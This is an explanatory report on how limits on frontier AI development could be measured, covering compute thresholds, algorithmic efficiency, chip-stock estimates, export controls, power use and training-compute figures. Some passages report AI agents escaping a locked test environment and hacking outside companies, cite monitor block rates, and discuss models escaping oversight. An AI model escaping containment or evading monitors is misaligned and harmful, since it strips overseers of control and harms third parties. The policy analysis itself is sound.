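# Indicators for limiting frontier AI development: absolute compute, efficiency and capability

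## What a limit on AI development has to measure

A limit on AI development is a rule that keeps companies from building AI systems beyond some point, or from advancing faster than some rate. The rule has to apply to something measurable, which could be the specialised chips that run AI, the amount of calculation used to build a model, or what the finished model can do. Most proposals concern the frontier, which means the most capable models at a given time, including those a company uses internally and has not released. Many aim at pacing, which means deliberately moderating how fast the frontier advances rather than stopping it.

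Measures of AI development can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to build its largest model one year and 10²⁶ the next, while better methods cut the operations needed for any given level of performance to a third. Whether the strain on safeguards and oversight appears to have risen or fallen depends on which of three correct measurements a regulator uses. Counting operations gives a fivefold rise. Tracking the operations needed to reach last year's performance gives a fall of two-thirds. Combining the two gives a fifteenfold rise, because the new model would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations with last year's methods.

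### The basic terms

The operations in this example are FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are the individual additions or multiplications that AI chips perform. FLOP measures an amount of work, like kilometres travelled, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a machine works, like kilometres per hour. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in 2025, used both. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), companies had to notify the government of any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and of any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run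 at their peak.

Compute, or computing power, is used mainly for training and inference. In training, computers process vast amounts of data and adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. A language model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it gets rewards for tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Inference means running the trained model, for customers or inside the company. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but users ask for a great many answers, and Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that inference already took most AI compute.

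Capability is what a model can do, such as find security flaws in software or prove a theorem. It has no natural unit, so researchers score models on sets of test tasks. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is how much capability a unit of compute yields relative to a base year; in the example it tripled. It improves when researchers find a better model design or training method. The standard case is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers but built much more capable models with them.

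### From chips to risk

A limit on AI development is meant to reduce risk. Nobody can measure risk directly, but people can measure some of the factors that lead to it. Installed chips provide compute, and developers use part of it to build models. Algorithmic efficiency determines how much capability they get from that compute. The risk from that capability depends on who has it and what defences they face. Each of these relationships is loose, so measuring installed chips gives only a weak indication of risk.

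Chips are the easiest part to count because they are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, and large clusters of them draw a lot of power. The usual indicator is the hardware stock, meaning all AI chips installed at a given time, which analysts express as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. It also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown their compute faster than the world total, so a leading developer can currently expand much faster than the global stock. Epoch AI expects this difference in growth rates to narrow within a few years if the top companies come to hold a much larger share of the stock.

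An indicator of the compute that developers actually use can cover the training of a single model (training compute) or all the compute a developer uses to improve its models, including experiments and data generation (R&D compute). It can also measure the share of a developer's compute that goes to a particular use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown for one company, in which 64% of compute goes to research on new capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 7% sits idle. Two companies with identical chips could divide their compute differently, and so put very different amounts into their next models.

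The strongest recent evidence against relying on simple compute counts concerns efficiency. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent improvement to algorithms, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator who still relied on that threshold in late 2026 would miss some of the strongest models. The disclosure is the company's own account. It also covers only most of the models, so Anthropic's very largest may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

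Indicators at the capability link include test scores, indices that combine many tests, and pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. It therefore measures the model only partway through its training.

Capability is also far from proportional to compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes each step up in capability as needing several times more compute than the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less capability than one might expect. If each step took ten times the compute of the last, for example, halving a developer's compute would set it back by about 0.3 of a step.

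How much risk a capability creates depends on defences. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argue that in cybersecurity, defenders with early access to a new model can find and repair flaws before attackers get hold of it. Nobody can patch the human body in the same way, so an equal gain in capability may do much more harm in biology. No indicator in use measures risk directly, though measures of oversight come closest. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitors had blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its AI agents, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That is reassuring if the monitors catch what they should, but the block rate alone doesn't show whether they do.

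Capable models now help with the research that makes the next models more efficient. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development and takes some part in more than 90% of it. McCandlish expects that as AI does more of the algorithmic research, progress could speed up even without much larger training runs. If he is right, efficiency will matter more and the amount of compute in a training run will matter less.

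### Development pressure and the concerns behind it

"Development pressure" is a working term here for the load that frontier AI development puts on safeguards, oversight and physical resources. It has no standard unit and probably could not have one, because it combines concerns that have to be measured in different ways.

Fist and Khan argue that serious harm from a model that escapes oversight becomes more likely if automated research improves models much faster than companies improve their monitoring and controls. They also worry that faster progress would concentrate power by widening the gap between the models companies have and those the public has, since companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release. The definition of the frontier therefore has to include unreleased models. For these concerns, the relevant measurements are the best model's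 capability and rate of improvement, regardless of the resources used to build it.

A different concern is that dangerous capability will become cheap enough for many actors to obtain. The relevant measures are then the compute needed to reach a fixed, dangerous level of capability and the number of actors who can afford it, while the best model's capability hardly matters. *backslashN's Shortform* concludes from Anthropic's disclosure that plans for international agreements tend to assume inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to be dangerous, and that this assumption weakens as the necessary size shrinks.

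Electricity and chip use is another concern, including for people who may have no view on rogue AI. It rises with physical compute, although more energy-efficient chips reduce the electricity needed. Customer service and frontier research count equally here, because a data centre draws power for both. Fist and Khan criticise a recently proposed ban on AI data centres on similar grounds. They argue that it would slow AI research but also block computing that could support economic growth and work on social problems.

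In the example year, pressure rose on all of these counts. The frontier advanced as far as a fifteenfold increase in compute would previously have moved it, anyone with a third of the budget could now match the previous year's best capability, and the developer's electricity bill very likely grew. Only the compute needed for a given capability fell, which makes dangerous capability cheaper. The comparison with climate policy is misleading here. A government that targets carbon emissions per unit of economic output welcomes a falling ratio because it wants the output and dislikes the carbon, whereas the output of AI development is itself a large part of the worry.

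In other years, electricity use and frontier capabilities might not rise together. If developers held compute constant while efficiency kept improving, electricity use would stay roughly flat as the frontier advanced and old capabilities got cheaper. If a company doubled its chips and used all the new ones to serve customers, electricity use would rise, but the frontier might not advance.

### Four forms of indicator

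Indicators differ in form as well as in which link in the chain they measure. The same numbers can be expressed as a level, a growth rate, a ratio or effective compute, which is physical compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A.

| Form | What it gives | In the example year |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The amount of something at a given time | 10²⁶ FLOP, up from 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Growth rate | How fast that amount is changing | Fivefold in a year; no change if it also grew fivefold the year before |
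| Ratio | One quantity divided by another | A third as much compute for the same capability |
| Effective compute | A × C, in base-year units | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifteen times the earlier figure |

A level can climb for years while its growth rate stays put, so people who watch the rate and people who watch the level will raise the alarm at different times. Growth rates also depend heavily on the period. In one analysis Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration in April 2024. Yet Fist and Khan note that as of August 2026 the same index showed no *recent* speed-up. Capability was rising throughout. (A ceiling on growth per year, or rate limit, has nothing to do with FLOP/s, despite the similar name.)

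Some indicators are ratios, such as compute intensity, which is compute divided by the capability obtained from it. Another is the share of research compute used for safety research. Anthropic put its own share at 6% for one week in July 2026. A ratio can improve through a change in either its numerator or its denominator, and a reader who sees only the ratio cannot tell which changed.

"Capability-normalised compute" can mean either the ratio of compute to capability or effective compute. In the example year, the ratio falls to a third of its starting value if capability is measured on a scale that grows in line with effective compute. Effective compute grows fifteenfold, so the two results differ by a factor of 45. A legal ceiling on the ratio would become easier to meet every time a developer's algorithms improved, whereas under a ceiling on effective compute, the example year's algorithmic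 improvement would cut the physical compute the developer could use to a third.

### Why the choice became practical in 2026

What a limit on AI development should measure was mostly a matter for specialists until the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The blogger thezvi emphasised in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down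 later and did not call for a slowdown now. The letter left open what those means should measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, took pacing to mean control over when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, which requires a way to specify that level. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that still no one knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. Since then, the debate has been largely about measurement. Larsen and Dean favour a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

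## Measuring the hardware stock

Nobody publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so analysts have to estimate it. The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database based on company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. In outline, analysts take the number of chips sold of each type, subtract those that owners have retired, multiply the rest by that type's performance and add up the results.

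### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reports its revenue from them every quarter but rarely says how many it sold. Epoch AI splits this revenue among Nvidia's models, using what the company tells investors about its sales mix, and divides each part by an estimated average price. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s, its newest model at the time, at roughly $43,000 each, for $23.3 billion in revenue. The price is uncertain, partly because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers. The 90% range for B300 sales that quarter is 461,000 to 638,000.

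Other makers disclose less. Epoch AI bases its figures for Google's TPUs on the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and an estimate of what each chip costs to produce. It relies on outside analysts for Huawei, and is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on Epoch AI's estimates when he disclosed the company's sales outside China up to October 2025. He reported 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the Blackwell generation (mainly the B200 and B300). Each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon and he counted both, so the comparable Blackwell figure is 3 million. Epoch AI's model had produced 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell, which is quite good for an estimate based mostly on revenue. Because chips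 can be counted in either way, a legal cap on their number would have to define what counts as one chip.

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total. AI chips probably last three to six years, but sales have grown so fast that the chips in its data for 2022 and 2023 account for only about 8% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. Removing all of them would barely change the total. This method works only while sales are growing quickly. Under a rule that froze or sharply cut sales, retirements would soon determine whether the stock grew or shrank, and a regulator would have to track them.

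### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Epoch AI measures chips in H100-equivalents, or H100e. It divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second, as listed in its specification, by the figure for the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. "Dense" means that the figure excludes a shortcut for skipping zeros, which can double the advertised speed. "8-bit" means that each number the chip works on has eight binary digits. Using fewer digits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact.

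Epoch AI's data for the third quarter of 2025, which it generated in January 2026, add up as follows.

| Chip | Chips sold | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 0.93 | 677,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 575,000 | 0.67 | 388,000 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 127,000 | 1.00 | 127,000 |
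| Google TPU v7 | 51,000 | 2.33 | 119,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 150,000 | 0.77 | 115,000 |
| Others | 181,000 | 1.22 | 222,000 |
| Total | 2,702,000 | 1.44 | 3,892,000 |

Google's TPU v6e sold more units than any other chip, but the two Blackwell models supplied 58% of the computing power with a third of the chips. A limit on the number of chips would therefore affect Google very differently from a limit on H100e.

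The conversion also depends on which specification one compares. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* rates the B200 at 9,000 trillion dense operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which implies about 4,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and the H100 has no comparable 4-bit mode. Nvidia usually sells the B200 in its large server racks, where the chip is rated about 10% faster. Comparing memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory, gives another ratio.

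| Basis of comparison | H100 | B200 | 100,000 B200s, in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, B200 alone (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 4,500 | 227,000 |
| 8-bit speed, B200 in a rack (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | about 5,000 | 253,000 |
| Fastest format on each chip (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 9,000 | 455,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 8 | 239,000 |

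The same building full of chips could count as anywhere from 227,000 to 455,000 H100e, depending on the number format used for the comparison. The highest figure is fair only for work that tolerates 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed because developers now use that format widely for inference and training, and the choice of format makes little difference when comparing most pairs of chips.

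A more serious problem is that H100e doesn't account for memory. When a language model writes an answer, the chip must keep fetching the model's numbers from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 and so counts as exactly one H100e, but it has 43% more memory bandwidth. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and for communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A regulator counting H100e would have missed much of the growth in the number of AI agents that companies can run.

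### Export controls as a working limit on hardware

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China based on their specifications. Its main unit is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The B200 scores 36,000 at either its 8-bit or 4-bit speed, so TPP avoids the ambiguity over number formats.

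The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by offering Chinese buyers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but did arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100, so each counts for as many H100e as the chip it replaced. Epoch AI's data include about 155,000 H100e of these two models up to the end of 2023.

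In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on link speed, which brought both models under the ban. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could assemble many small chips that each fell below a TPP of 4,800. The new rule restricted any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 5.92, and added a licensing tier for less powerful chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2.

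Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. Epoch AI counts each H20 as 0.15 H100e, so the nearly 1.5 million in its data amount to only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has more memory bandwidth than an H100, so it is good for running models. A limit based on arithmetic had again allowed a chip that was valuable for other reasons, and in April 2025 the government restricted the H20, this time because of its memory and link speeds.

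The Commerce Department loosened the policy in January 2026. Exporters still need a licence to ship chips to China, but the department began to review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, but the B200 exceeds them. The new TPP limit is more than four times the 2022 threshold.

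All these thresholds apply to individual chips, so they do not limit the total stock. The US has come closest to limiting the stock with a January 2025 rule that would have capped many countries each at a total of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on being able to check who ends up using a chip, detect smuggling through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting chips or combining weaker ones. The controls themselves don't provide these abilities. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, compared with 72% in the US. The controls probably contributed to that gap, but the shares don't show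 how much.

### The size of the stock and its growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100e. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave about 20 million for the end of 2025, with fuller coverage of the last months of that year. Most of the individual estimates behind these totals have 90% ranges that span a factor of about two. Errors partly cancel when the estimates are added, but a wrong assumption about Nvidia's prices would bias many of them in the same direction.

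Those figures cover chips sold, some of which had not yet been installed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took it about three months. If that was typical, about 16 million H100e were installed at the end of 2025, but if installation typically took six months, the total was about 12 million. Because the market is growing so quickly, even a short delay makes a large difference, so the installed stock is more uncertain than the sales total suggests. Installed chips may also sit idle, which would further reduce the amount of computing done.

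Growth in the stock is easily confused with growth in the flow of new chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1), but it had fitted that trend to quarterly sales, which are a flow. In its latest estimate, from October 2026, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

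The stock roughly tripled in 2025. Sales in the last quarter of that year were about 4 million H100e, and if they kept growing 2.5-fold a year, cumulative sales would reach about 49 million by the end of 2026. Even at a constant 4 million a quarter, cumulative sales would rise by 80% in 2026. Holding the stock steady would require cutting new sales to the level of retirements, which is far more drastic than ending sales growth.

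### Owners, users and purposes

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone has about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's share consists of its own TPUs. A regulator could therefore measure most of the stock by covering only a handful of companies.

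But most of the owners don't build frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers used at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
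| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's installed compute if chips take three months to come online, and 51% if they take six. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how those companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses, such as renting them to customers or choosing what people see on Instagram.

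It isn't always clear who counts as the user, either. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and including that hardware could raise OpenAI's total by around 25%. Chips can also move from one user to another without changing the stock. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e in Memphis, Tennessee, from its competitor xAI. An indicator based on the world stock or on ownership would not have changed, even though Anthropic gained compute equal to a quarter of what it was using at the end of 2025.

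A stock figure also does not show how the chips are being used. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Ansari describes software that could eventually help to partly fill this gap, having recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. However, the operators were cooperating, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work.

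### Power as a substitute unit

Regulators who cannot count chips can measure data centres' electricity use instead. Facilities already meter their power, and Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. OpenAI, the only frontier developer to have published its computing capacity over several years, reported it in gigawatts: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

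Converting a site's power into H100e requires knowing which chips it uses. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but the site needs roughly twice that per chip to cover the rest of the servers, networking and cooling. A 100-megawatt site could therefore hold about 71,000 H100s. It could hold only about 42,000 B200s, at 1,200 watts each, but those would be worth 105,000 H100e. With A100s, the generation before the H100, it would provide about 39,000 H100e. The overhead is easy to leave out. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the stock needs over 10 gigawatts, which is about what the chips alone would draw, so the data centres probably need closer to 20.

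A fixed power limit gets weaker each year because chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year while their power needs doubled, so computation per watt rose 25% a year. At that rate, a 100-megawatt cap would allow about three times as much computation after five years and over nine times as much after ten.

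OpenAI's figures suggest that the cap could weaken even faster. Its estimated compute per megawatt rose from about 515 H100e in 2023 to 917 in 2025, about a third each year. But the 2023 power figure is heavily rounded, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the H100e figures are calculated from the power figures and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. The increase therefore largely reflects Nvidia's progress and is not independent confirmation.

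Power use is also weak evidence of what hardware is being used for. Climate simulations can draw as much power as AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms.

Individual sites have been growing faster than the supercomputers in the 2025 study. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It rose from 80,000 H100e that month to 300,000 by June 2025. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, later reached about 700,000 H100e on 1.1 gigawatts, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI examined in November 2026 had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

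### Whether longer lead times will slow the growth

Physical constraints might slow the growth of the hardware stock even without regulation. Epoch AI argues in an essay that investors won't commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once while the returns are uncertain. Instead, they will build in stages, perhaps ten times larger each time, and wait to see how each stage pays off. The wait gets longer as the projects grow. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years, a very large power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

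When the essay was written, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but lengthening delays could push it back to about 2035. However, according to the essay, companies can sometimes build much faster (xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days), and the added delay could be well under a year.

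Spending in 2026 has not followed this path so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both well above 2.2. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the increase is due to chip rental prices, which rose by about 30% in 2026. More importantly, a developer that rents can avoid much of the delay by taking over capacity that others have already built, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

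That option will disappear if the leading developers' compute keeps growing faster than everyone else's. In Epoch AI's example, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year would use about 80% of it within five years.

The world figures are slightly more favourable to the argument. Growth in new capacity fell after 2023, but it fell from an exceptional surge, so the drop is little evidence about construction times. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Money could be the tighter constraint. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the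 year, after which they would have to draw on savings or outside funds to keep building at the same pace.

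## Measuring the compute used to develop models

The number of chips a developer has is a poor guide to the compute used to train any particular model, because the same chips can serve customers, run small experiments or train one very large model. Laws on frontier AI therefore use the training compute of a single model. Developers know this figure but rarely publish it, so outsiders estimate it from the model's size and training data, or from the hardware used to train it.

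### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method estimates training compute by counting arithmetic operations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, it does about four more operations per parameter for each token to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens.

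The second method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed they reached in practice.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024, to try both.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware | 30.84 million H100-hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

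The chip-hours are equivalent to 16,000 H100s running for about 80 days, and Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%. The second estimate, based on chip-hours, is 16% higher than the first, probably because chip-hours include restarts and other time when training made no progress. Epoch AI uses the first estimate.

The first method requires the number of parameters a model uses for each token, which in many newer models is smaller than the total. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so entering the total would overstate its training compute eighteenfold.

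Outsiders often know neither the parameter count nor the training hardware of closed models. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores, based on the scores of models whose compute is known. When it checked this method against known models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have wrongly placed it above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Such estimates cannot be used to check whether compute predicts capability, since the method assumes that it does.

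The methods can give widely different estimates for the same closed model. Epoch AI used test scores to estimate 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In a separate analysis of the company's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30% utilisation, that would be about 9 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of this range is above 10²⁶, the threshold in two US state laws, while the estimate from test scores is below it.

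A regulator can avoid much of this guesswork by requiring developers to report their own figures, although there is no agreed standard for what to include. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that the exact method of counting isn't critical while the compute used in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. That is right for models far above or below a threshold, but many are close to it. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but couldn't rule out.

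### The largest training runs

Few public compute estimates exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. In October, the New York Times published an estimate of nearly 10²⁷ operations for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The OpenAI figures below come from Internazionale's translation of that article, *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), and the figures for xAI's Grok models come from Epoch AI.

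| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ |

OpenAI's disclosures about Astra's hardware make the estimate plausible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, and Huang identified the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 of them would take about five months to do 10²⁷ operations, or half as long with 8-bit numbers.

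According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. Developers have achieved this by using more chips at once, buying better chips and training for longer. Training runs may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit that developers would reach around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would then grow only about 3.6-fold a year.

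Training compute for the largest publicly estimated runs has recently grown more slowly than the trend of fivefold a year. Astra came out 14 months after Grok 4 and used about twice as much training compute, while growth on trend would have meant more than six times as much. The compute estimates for both models are uncertain, and a developer may have done a larger run that outsiders don't know about.

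The largest run doesn't necessarily produce the best model. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. The 2026 Claude models that McCandlish described used at most about a tenth of Astra's estimated compute.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

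OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to continue this pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

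Epoch AI attributes this to a change in method. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is everything done to the model afterwards. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning to make models reason through problems at length. Tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, and could now get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data.

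OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. But that would have taken more experiments and more high-quality training problems, and the company was under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and would have seen this as a disaster.

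An indicator based on the final training run would therefore have fallen from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, even though OpenAI's models improved. Meanwhile, the company's annual spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected training compute to start rising again, because once post-training makes up much of a run, tripling it nearly triples the run's total compute. The estimate for Astra fits that prediction.

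### What a single-run figure leaves out

Experiments are the largest omission. Before a final run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

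| Developer | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

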